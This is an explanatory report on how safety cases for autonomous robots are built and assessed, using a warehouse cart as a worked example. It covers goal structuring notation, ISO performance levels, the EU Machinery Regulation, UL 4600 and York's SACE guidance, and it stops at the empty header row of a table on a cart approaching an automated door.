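# Assessing Safety-Case Methods for Autonomous Robots: Auditability and Scalability

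## Safety cases, autonomous robots and the three claims made for a method

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or an independent assessor examines and challenges it. The case makes a main claim, for example that a reactor is safe to restart, and an argument links that claim to evidence such as test results, engineering analyses and sometimes mathematical proofs. Developers of autonomous robots, machines that sense their surroundings and choose their own movements, adopted safety cases more recently than the nuclear and oil industries. They often describe their methods for building a safety case as systematic, auditable or scalable, and standards bodies and certifiers have to judge whether those descriptions are justified.

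### Where the practice came from

Britain's nuclear industry was the country's first to adopt safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six industries, describes how a fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965 and which introduced licences and safety cases. The offshore oil industry adopted them only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations. On the railways, the 1987 fire at King's Cross station and the 1988 crash at Clapham changed how managers assessed risk, and privatisation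 then divided the network among many companies. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force in February 1994. In 2006, according to the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2016), the government replaced the safety case requirement with a similar duty to run a safety management system, which train operators use as the basis for a safety certificate.

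Safety cases go with goal-setting regulation, which Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains with two old factory rules. A 1965 regulation prescribed a solution by forbidding anyone to use a power press after a change of tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal instead, requiring firms to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely but leaving them to work out which parts and how. Under goal-setting rules, the regulator needs the safety case to show how a firm means to reach the goal. Once the regulator accepts the case, Wilkinson explains, running the installation in any other way is an offence.

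Wilkinson thinks operators gain most from preparing the safety case. While writing its own, one offshore operator noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Such stories make it plausible that the practice helps, but they come from a supporter. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. Aircraft certification doesn't use them and has an excellent record.

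### What autonomy changes

A cart robot that carries goods through a warehouse at 2 m/s, somewhat faster than most people walk, must not strike anyone. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) notes that the classical way to protect workers was to separate them from robots with physical barriers. Driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway rely on the same idea. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that barriers keep people off the track there and signals control the traffic, and that such systems have good safety records.

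The cart does not run on a track. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) describes a warehouse much like the one where the cart would work: automated doors between rooms open as the vehicle approaches, other vehicles pick and deliver packages, and a worker may appear at any point. The developer of such a robot has to state its operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in road-vehicle standards), meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the developer claims it is safe. The same robot can need a different safety case in a different domain. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or in a retirement home. The hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, would be quite different in each.

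It is harder to argue that the cart's perception is safe than that its brakes are. The cart finds people with a detector that engineers trained on example images, so there is no written rule for what a person looks like to check the software against. A dead camera is a component fault, but the detector can also miss a worker crouching beside a pallet when every part works. Unsafe behaviour without a component fault is called a performance limitation. For hardware and conventional software, engineers have fault models, which are tested theories of how things go wrong, and use them to decide what to control and test. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of industrial and academic specialists, concludes that learned components still lack such a theory.

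One response is to keep the learned component out of the safety argument. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) wrote an example safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond and might collide with the walls or contents. They judged that no safety claim could yet rest on the robot's image classifier. Their simpler design relies on whiskers around the robot that trip switches on contact and cut power to the propellers. An assessor can fully understand this mechanism, but a robot with only this protection cannot steer around obstacles, and the ability to do so was part of the reason for making it autonomous.

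People fill in what their instructions leave out. A driver told to take a pallet to bay 12, for example, does not need to be told whether to squeeze past a colleague on a ladder. When a robot works without a supervisor, these unstated decisions pass to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the setting. McDermid and colleagues regard this transfer as the most fundamental challenge in the field. Ordinary failures also become more serious when nobody is present to take over.

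A safety case describes one version of a system, but the cart's maker may release new software every month. Troubitsyna and colleagues contrast the quick release cycles of autonomous systems with the slow, largely manual evaluation of safety cases. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe producing evidence as labour-intensive and error-prone even before any update. Developers also often keep evidence from development separate from evidence from operation, which *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) identifies as a cause of fragmented, hard-to-maintain arguments.

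*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several projects and lists what each still lacks. A fire-fighting drone needs, among other things, a way to handle uncertain perception and assurance for its learned sensing. For a robot that grasps space debris, the open problem is whether simulation results carry over to the hardware.

### A safety case for the cart

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its symbols. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, presents a claim. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. The author may place a strategy between a goal and its sub-goals to describe how the sub-goals support the goal. Context fixes the scope of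 a claim, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly through other goals.

A small tree for the cart could look like this, with the description of the operating domain attached to the top goal as context:

- G1, the top goal: the cart does not strike a person while it carries goods through this warehouse at up to 2 m/s.
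  - A1, an assumption attached to G1: people approach the cart no faster than 1.5 m/s, a walking pace.
  - G2, a sub-goal: the cart detects every person in or near its path at a distance of at least 4 m.
    - Evidence: a report on detection trials with people standing, walking and crouching, in the warehouse's own lighting.
  - G3, a sub-goal: after a detection, the cart comes to rest before it and the person meet.
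    - Evidence: a stopping-distance calculation, and braking trials with a full load on the warehouse floor.
  - G4, a sub-goal: if a sensor, controller or brake fails, the cart still stops safely.
    - Evidence: a part-by-part failure analysis, and records of trials in which engineers disabled each part on purpose.

The 4 m in G2 comes from a calculation, shown here with illustrative figures. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react and then slows at 2 m/s². It covers 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m before the brakes act and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m while braking, so it travels 1.6 m in 1.3 s. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.95 m. The detector must therefore detect the person at 3.55 m, and 4 m leaves a modest margin. If the person runs at 4 m/s instead, the required distance rises to 6.8 m and the argument fails at A1, the only statement without supporting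 evidence, although every test report is still accurate.

The tree also separates two kinds of danger. G4 covers component faults, and an engineer testing for them, for example by pulling out a cable, knows fairly well what to try. G2 covers cases like the crouching worker, where the list of things to try is open-ended.

A neat diagram can give a false sense of rigour, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. Nor does it prove that the argument guided anyone's work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes that teams sometimes draw the diagram afterwards to document decisions they have already made. Another competent team might also draw the cart's tree differently, perhaps with a sub-goal for the automated doors. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, finds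 a lack of standardisation in how developers should construct GSN arguments, and it uses "safety case" and "safety assurance argumentation" for two different things.

### Three words as tests

This freedom is one reason developers are keen to describe their methods as orderly. McDermid and colleagues subtitle their article "A Systematic Approach". Lloyd's Register Foundation presents the BIG Argument, York's whole-system approach to AI safety cases, as "sustainable, scalable and practical". An assessor can do little with such adjectives until someone defines a test for them. The working definitions below are stricter than developers' own use of the words.

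A method is systematic if it has defined steps, outputs and completion criteria, so that different competent teams cover the same ground. To test this, an assessor could give two teams the same cart and warehouse, keep them apart, and compare the hazards they list. If one team finds 40, the other 36, and 30 appear on both lists, the teams have found 46 between them and agree on about 65 per cent. The assessor would then ask which step of the method should have produced each of the other 16. Developers most easily leave out completion criteria. McDermid and colleagues set out phases with named outputs, but they concede that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. It therefore meets the working definition's requirements for steps and outputs, but only partly meets the requirement for completion criteria.

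Auditable means that an outsider can trace every claim to versioned evidence and check the judgement made on it. Here the assessor could pick G2, ask for the detection report, note the software version, and check on the warehouse floor that the cart is running it. This is slow but simple. The judgement is harder to check, because the assessor needs written reasons, as well as a signature, from the person who decided that the trials with crouching people were sufficient.

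A method is scalable if assurance effort grows more slowly than the number of robots, sites and releases, with no loss of justified confidence. Ten warehouses with monthly updates produce 120 combinations of site and release a year. At 100 hours each, the reviews would take 12,000 hours. A method that let engineers re-examine only the claims affected by an update might reduce this to 1,200 hours, but so would one that let them skip necessary checks. An assessor should therefore count the hours and also plant a few known errors, such as a braking report for tyres the robot no longer uses, to see whether the shorter review still catches them.

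A method can pass one of these tests because it fails another. With a fixed checklist of thirty questions about warehouse carts, any auditor can confirm that the developer has answered all thirty, the cost per site is low, and two teams who use it will agree almost perfectly. But the teams will also share the checklist's blind spots. If it was written with open aisles in mind, both teams may fail to ask what happens when an automated door opens and a worker is standing behind it. Agreement between teams is therefore weak evidence that they have found every hazard.

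An argument written for this particular cart in this particular building is more likely to include the door. But it takes skilled people many hours, and the next building, with different doors, needs a new argument. It is also harder to review because the assessor cannot compare it line by line with the last one. Sujan and colleagues report that critics of prescriptive regulation complained of bureaucratic habits and poorly understood risks, but that the freedom of goal-based regulation calls for strong review, and many sectors have never properly defined what makes a safety case acceptable. Troubitsyna and colleagues want standards for autonomous systems both to give enough technical guidance and to be easy to check, which they admit is difficult. Reusable templates for parts of the argument, called safety argument patterns, are an obvious compromise, provided that whoever fills one in still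 examines the building.

### Who checks what

People outside the field often use "audit", "assessment", "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably, which can lead a buyer to badly overestimate what a document proves. An audit checks that the developer followed a process and kept complete records, while an assessment judges whether the result is safe enough. Suppose the cart's detection report has the right version number and the required signature, but describes trials with only two crouching people, both in bright clothing. An audit would find nothing wrong with the report, but a good assessor would object to it. The working sense of "auditable" is therefore broader than what an audit requires, because it includes the reasons behind each judgement.

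Certification is a third party's statement that a product or process meets stated requirements. Its value depends on those requirements, which may cover the cart's brakes, the whole cart or only the maker's paperwork. Accreditation is a higher body's finding that the organisation doing the assessing is competent and impartial, though an accredited organisation can still misjudge a particular cart.

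Assessing a safety case also requires visiting the site. Wilkinson reports that British regulators assessed the document and then checked that practice on the installation matched it. They found some well-run installations with poor safety cases, and some poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were.

Engineers hold four different views about what should persuade any of these people. The oldest is that a robot should meet fixed requirements, including a set grade of reliability, or performance level, for each function that protects people. Supporters of structured argument, the approach behind the UL 4600 standard and York's SACE guidance, want the developer to make and defend a case for each system in the setting where it will be used. Specialists in formal methods prefer to prove that dangerous behaviour cannot occur, or to add a simple monitor that overrides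 the robot when it is about to do something dangerous. Others want to measure how often the robot fails, first in tests and then at work.

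## The view that robots should meet fixed safety requirements

Machinery engineers work from lists of safety requirements. A committee of manufacturers, users and safety authorities agrees what can go wrong with a kind of machine, which protective measures are acceptable and how reliable each one has to be. An assessor then checks a particular machine against the list. Engineers who take this view of robots would keep the method for machines that steer themselves, because parts such as brakes still do the same job.

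The best argument for fixed requirements is that they help assessors agree. Two assessors who test a brake under the same standard measure the same things and apply the same pass mark, so they should reach the same verdict. They are less likely to agree when reading a freely written safety argument. Standards also help firms that have little safety experience of their own. About 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation. A firm of thirty people that builds carts has probably never had a serious accident to learn from, but for a few hundred pounds it can buy a standard based on the experience of people who have.

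### From hazards to a performance level

The work begins with ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment. The designer first sets the machine's limits by specifying its intended use, the people who will be near it, and foreseeable misuse, such as warehouse staff riding on the cart. The designer then lists the hazards, such as the cart striking someone, crushing them against a rack, or dropping its load.

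For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk from the severity and probability of harm, and decides whether it needs reducing. The designer first tries to design out the hazard, then adds protection, and only then relies on warnings and training. A lower top speed therefore comes before a detector, and a detector before a warning sign. The designer then repeats the assessment, because a new measure can create a new hazard. For example, a cart that brakes harder is more likely to throw its load. The European Union legally requires much the same process of anyone who sells machinery there.

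Some protective measures depend on the control system, and the designer specifies these as safety functions. For the cart, one safety function would be to stop before reaching a person who enters the area ahead. ISO 13849-1 grades such functions by performance level (PL), and each level has a band of permitted rates for dangerous failures, which are failures that prevent the function from working.

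| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer finds the level a function needs by asking whether the injury could be serious and irreversible, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they could realistically get out of the way. A loaded cart can crush someone, and workers are around it all shift, but at 2 m/s most people can step aside, so the function needs PL d. In an aisle too narrow for stepping aside, it needs PL e. The judgement about whether people can get out of the way can therefore tighten the target tenfold, and two honest assessors could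 differ on it.

Standards for particular machines remove some of these judgements. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including carts like this one, and requires PL d for detecting people. For testing, it replaces the person with two pieces that any test house can make: a cylinder 200 mm across and 600 mm long, lying on the floor, and an upright cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high, roughly the size of a lower leg. The standard also covers the route. Where a person has less than half a metre beside the truck to stand clear, the site needs extra measures such as a lower speed.

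ISO 10218 serves a similar purpose for industrial robot arms. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that installs the arm in a production line. The 2011 edition set a default of performance level d (PL d) with a two-channel design for nearly every safety function, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for each function separately. The 2025 edition also includes limits on contact force and pressure for people who work beside a robot, which were previously in a separate document.

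### The cart's stop function

The stop function is a chain. A sensor picks up the person, a logic unit issues the stop command and a brake acts, and if any one of them fails dangerously the cart does not stop. With failures this rare the designer can simply add the rates. Take these illustrative values:

- sensor: 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- logic unit: 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- brake: 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- whole function: 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

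The total falls within the band for PL d and equals one dangerous failure in about 2.9 million hours, or 326 years of continuous running. The designer can also use the sum to decide where to spend money, since halving the brake's failure rate lowers the total slightly more than cutting the sensor's rate to a tenth. A fleet of a thousand carts that each run 6,000 hours a year would have about two dangerous failures annually. A failure would injure someone only if a person were in the way.

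Besides a low enough calculated failure rate, PL d requires a suitable architecture. This usually means either two channels, so that one fault cannot disable the function, or a single channel that the system tests automatically and often. A single cause could still disable both channels, so the designer has to deal with shared power supplies, heat and vibration. Systematic faults, such as a mistake in the software or the specification, would be present in every copy of the cart, and no failure rate describes them. To guard against them, the standard requires an orderly development process with reviews, tests and control of changes.

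The last step is validation, in which engineers, preferably ones who did not design the function, check by analysis and testing that it meets its specification. They disconnect a sensor, short a wire or cut the power, and see whether the cart still stops.

This method fits the working definitions of systematic and auditable very well. It has a completion criterion, because the level the function achieves must at least equal the level it needs, and an outsider can trace each rate in the sum to a component's data sheet. It also scales rather well, because the maker of a safety-rated sensor pays for its assessment once and sells the sensor to thousands of machine builders.

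### A detector with no fault

The sum includes only the rates at which components fail. Suppose the cart's sensor is a camera with a trained detector, people cross the cart's path 20 times an hour, and the detector misses one crossing in 100,000 even when every part is working. The detector would then miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ crossings an hour, which is nearly 600 times the total rate of component faults and too high even for PL a. To match the fault rate, it could miss no more than one crossing in 57 million. Many misses would cause no harm because the person would move aside, so these are not injury rates. But the gap is so large that the difference between a PL c and a PL d brake hardly matters.

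Conventional sensors also have performance limitations, but an engineer can usually state them in a sentence, which nobody can do for the blind spots of a trained detector. For example, a safety laser scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor and responds to anything in it above a certain size and reflectivity. It will detect the feet of a crouching worker unless a pallet hides them, but it will miss an arm that reaches down from a shelf without crossing the plane. Known limits can still be awkward for the people on site. At an April 2025 meeting, a representative of the European Trade Union Institute described cases in which workers had to wear special "detectable" clothing (minutes in European Commission, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

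Critics see the missed person as a sign of a wider mismatch between existing safety frameworks and autonomous robots. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that these frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled environments, whereas autonomous machines make decisions in unstructured ones. European legislators partly agreed in the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, which cites a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in product safety law for AI and robotics. The preamble also mentions construction sites as an example of the unstructured places where newer machines may work.

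### Keeping the learned part out of the safety function

Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that the cart can use machine learning to choose its route, as long as the learned software does not control the stop function's scanner, logic unit or brake. Whatever route the cart takes, it still stops when something enters the protective field in front of it, and the calculation above still holds. The whiskers on Anderson and Dennis's nuclear robot work on the same principle, and run-time monitors extend it to conditions more complicated than contact or distance.

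Official guidance covers this arrangement. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI techniques into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs further methods, which engineers can identify, and no sufficient set of methods is known for the third. The testing company Nemko points out that a technical report gives guidance and imposes no requirements.

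Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part again includes conventional safety functions as protection for systems that use AI. The third part, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on it in April 2026.

Industry seems to have chosen confinement already. At the April 2025 meeting, the rapporteur for the European standards bodies told the European Commission that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems, and that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on the subject.

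Confinement makes the cart less productive. A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so the cart has to stop for both. With the braking figures from the earlier example, slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s reduces the clear floor the cart needs in front of an approaching person from 3.55 m to 1.75 m. A confined cart in a crowded aisle therefore moves slowly or stands still, and the developer is soon tempted to use the learned detector to decide which objects matter. Doing so makes the detector part of the safety function and ends the confinement.

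### Robots that cannot simply stop

Confinement also depends on having a safe state. Intertek's *How Autonomous Robots are Safely Operating in Everyday Public Spaces* (2026) explains that if a machine such as a floor-cleaning robot loses its position or a sensor fails, the safe state is in most cases to stop and stay stopped. But a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If it weighs 70 kg and is carrying a crate, an emergency stop that cuts its power could injure a worker next to it. Part of the balance control therefore has to keep running during a stop, which makes it part of the safety function, and it is far harder to assess than a brake that a spring applies when the power fails.

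No existing standard fit industrial mobile robots that balance actively well. According to a proposal posted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out nuclear sites, dangerous loads such as molten metal, and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls. A second part will cover integrating these robots into a workplace.

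*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says work on the standard began in July 2025 and describes multi-day meetings where manufacturers and safety engineers debate the draft wording. By mid-2026 ISO had a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage at which requirements can still change considerably. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard too. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots that don't balance and don't count as trucks.

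A factory that bought a walking robot in 2026 had no finished standard to check it against. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. The same complaint appears in the headline of an October 2026 interview, *Wir haben die Roboter, aber noch nicht alle Spielregeln* ("We have the robots, but not yet all the rules") (Christa, 2026). On the view that robots should meet fixed requirements, a standard's list of hazards and safety measures is valuable because a committee has agreed on it. Some delay is therefore unavoidable, since the committee's members can agree only after they have seen enough machines at work.

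### What European law requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers will continue to assess their own machines, but six categories of product will require assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has put forward. Four categories cover conventional products, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. The notified body can examine a specimen of the product, approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify each unit. The European Union justifies including self-evolving systems by citing their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A cart manufacturer does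 not need a new third-party assessment merely for fitting a bought-in detector that has already passed one.

Under the European Union's technical requirements, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. A self-evolving machine must keep to its defined task and space, remain correctable at all times, and record data on its safety-related decisions. The maker must ensure these data are kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A detector that kept learning in the warehouse would have to satisfy that rule after every adjustment, so most makers will probably freeze the software before delivery.

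It is unclear whether freezing a detector takes it out of the strict category. According to the preamble, the third-party rule does not cover software "incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen detector no longer learns, but it was produced by learning. Intertek (2025) interprets the law as concerned with what a system can do, not only with when it learns, so the rule could cover frozen models. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this wider reading, though the reading may still be right.

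The Commission's official guide should help, though it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a compliance software firm, reports that four chapters of the official guide had been released by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed the text on AI safety functions and were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

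Before the 2026 Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a machine with a high-risk AI system was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed obligations of the EU's AI Act. The Omnibus lifts most of the AI Act obligations from machinery and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It does not change the list of categories that need third-party assessment by a notified body, or the assessment procedures. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the duties without abolishing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

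This gives manufacturers another reason to confine autonomy. If the cart's learned software only plans routes and a conventional scanner protects people, the cart has no self-evolving safety function and the strict category does not apply. The scanner falls into a less strict category, for devices that detect people. Its maker may self-assess after following harmonised standards, which the EU has officially listed as giving a presumption of compliance. However, the European Commission confirmed in 2025 that if the standards are late, the maker must go to a notified body. Draft minutes from the European Commission (2026) show that, as of April, it had not yet made its first decision on standards under the Regulation.

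Assessors have fewer fixed requirements to check a cart against if it relies on a learned detector to protect people. In August 2026 EUROGIP noted that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, makers may use any listed AI Act standards that exist, or show in their technical file that another solution meets the legal requirements. A notified body that receives such a file in 2027 may find no agreed miss rate and no test piece for a crouching worker. It will have the maker's trial results and will have to judge the maker's reasons for thinking them sufficient.

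## The view that developers should present a structured safety argument

When a notified body has no list to check a developer's reasons against, it has to judge the reasons themselves. Supporters of structured argument would want it to do so even if it had a list. They think the developer of an autonomous robot should explain why that particular robot is safe in the place it will be used, and lay out the explanation so that a reviewer can find its weakest step.

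The best argument for this view is that nobody has enough experience of a new robot doing a new job to list the ways it could fail. A committee can do this for brakes because thousands of firms have built them. A robot's hazards also depend on the place as much as on the machine. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) compares what a safety case has to cover in four fields. A railway robot must not stray into operational areas, and its developer has to consider trespassers and thieves. An underwater robot has to interpret unpredictable surroundings with no human watching. For a nuclear robot, the advice is to limit the safety claims to the autonomous parts and to integrate proven technology. A committee that tried to cover all of these would write a very long list, most of it irrelevant to any one robot.

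In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) add that the terminology of existing standards focuses on specifically identified hazards and assumes that a human is supervising. Without a driver, the vehicle has to enforce its own operating limits, even as situations that nobody listed keep arising.

A written argument also helps a reviewer see which claims to challenge. The cart's braking reports were all accurate, and only the diagram revealed that nobody had evidence for the walking speed in A1. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls an assurance case, another name for a safety case, "the most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous systems. That is expert opinion, and it doesn't fill the gap that Sujan and colleagues found in the empirical evidence.

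### UL 4600

The best-known standard of this kind is UL 4600, which the American non-profit Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a talk in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told the magazine that the group was "standardizing the safety case" rather than the product.

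The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case made up of claims, argument and evidence. The case must cover nearly everything the vehicle's safety depends on, including support outside the vehicle. The standard does not mandate a design process. For example, the developer must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable method to identify the hazards. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the required topics, which include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, validation of machine learning, and interaction with people who are not operating the machine.

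Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts for things the developer might have forgotten. The prompts are graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Mobility Engineering mentions some quite unusual ones, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle and the problem of detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft that went to the vote. A developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it reports objects that are not there). For G2 in the cart's case, writing that the detector "performed well" with crouching people would therefore not be enough.

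Two honest teams could still report different things. Suppose 100 people cross in front of the cart, the camera takes 50 pictures of each, and the detector misses the person in 50 of the 5,000 pictures. The miss rate per picture is 1 per cent whether the detector missed 50 people once each, and so detected everyone in their other pictures, or missed one person in all 50 pictures and never detected them.

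UL 4600 sets no limit on either rate and does not define an acceptable level of risk. Instead, it requires the safety case to be reasonably complete and well formed. A complete case addresses the required topics and the relevant prompts. In a well-formed case, the evidence supports the arguments and the arguments support the claims. A case could meet both criteria and still describe a robot that most warehouse workers would consider too dangerous.

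UL describes the standard as suitable for mining, agriculture and drones as well as cars, and Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the firm Edge Case Research, presented it to an American mine-safety partnership. But its drafters wrote the first edition's prompts with light road vehicles in mind and made no specific attempt to cover other uses. The cart's maker should expect to write its own prompts about racking, pallets and automated doors.

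The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the main addition, autonomous trucking. The third edition's scope clause calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and tells design teams to add to the prompts.

### Who judges a UL 4600 case

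*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, one of the standard's principal contributors, describes two reviews that determine whether a safety case conforms. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. This assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm.

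The second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) renamed the first review from "self-audit" to "self-assessment", which fits better because this is the review that asks whether the robot is safe enough. There is a practical reason to keep that question in-house, since the engineers who trained a detector know how it behaves better than an outsider does. But it leaves the hardest question to colleagues of the people who built the robot. In the cart's case, the independent assessor could find every link in the argument in order and leave a colleague with a delivery deadline to object that the trials used only two crouching people, both brightly dressed.

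UL 4600 also doesn't require the developer to show its reasoning to outsiders. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the case, and the developer receives no certificate. The developer largely decides how much of its reasoning is open to review, although supporters of structured argument promise to expose that reasoning.

### York's eight stages

UL 4600 gives the developer questions to answer but does not prescribe a method. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, provides one. SACE has 31 activities in eight stages, which run alongside the developer's ordinary safety engineering.

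| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describes what the robot does by itself, where, and in which situations | Model of the operating domain, definition of autonomous capabilities, operating scenarios, validation reports |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examines each decision the robot can make | Decision analysis, list of hazardous scenarios, validation report |
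| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies how the whole robot must behave | Definition of "sufficiently safe", system-level requirements, any reduced operating domains, justification |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides those requirements among the robot's parts | Requirements for each level of the design, justification |
| 5. Design | Chooses and reviews a design that can meet the requirements | Design, development log, justification, independent review |
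| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design itself creates | Safety analysis, changes to the design or requirements |
| 7. Operation out of context | Plans for the robot leaving its operating domain | Hazard analysis, boundary and transition assessments, minimum risk strategy with justification and verification |
| 8. Verification | Tests the robot, or proves properties of a model of it | Strategy, plan, log, results |

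The team ends every stage by filling in a safety argument pattern, so it builds the safety case as it develops the robot. It repeats stages 4 to 6 for each level of the design, for example the whole cart, then its sensing system, then a single camera. The team may also return to an earlier stage because of something it discovers later.

Some of the advice is specific enough to change a design. In stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share limitations, so a second copy of the cart's camera would probably miss the same crouching worker. In stage 6, they adapt HAZOP, an established technique where engineers apply guidewords to each part of a design and ask how it could deviate from what was intended. For a detector, the guideword "part of" could mean that it sees a pallet truck but not the forks. They suggest adding "erroneous but credible" as a guideword for information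 that is wrong but believable.

SACE also has a limited scope. It assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", stops at deployment, and treats robots one at a time, so a fleet of carts that coordinate their routes would need further analysis. Separate York guidance, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning.

### Stage 2: the cart at an automated door

In stage 2, the team breaks a scenario into steps and finds the points at which the robot makes a decision. For each decision, it compares the real state of the world with what the robot believes, and works through the robot's options. Suppose the cart is approaching an automated door that has just opened. A person may or may not be in the doorway, the cart may or may not believe that someone is there, and it can keep its speed, slow down, change path or stop. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, although a few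 are impossible. These are the most useful:

| Person in the doorway? | Cart's belief | Cart's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
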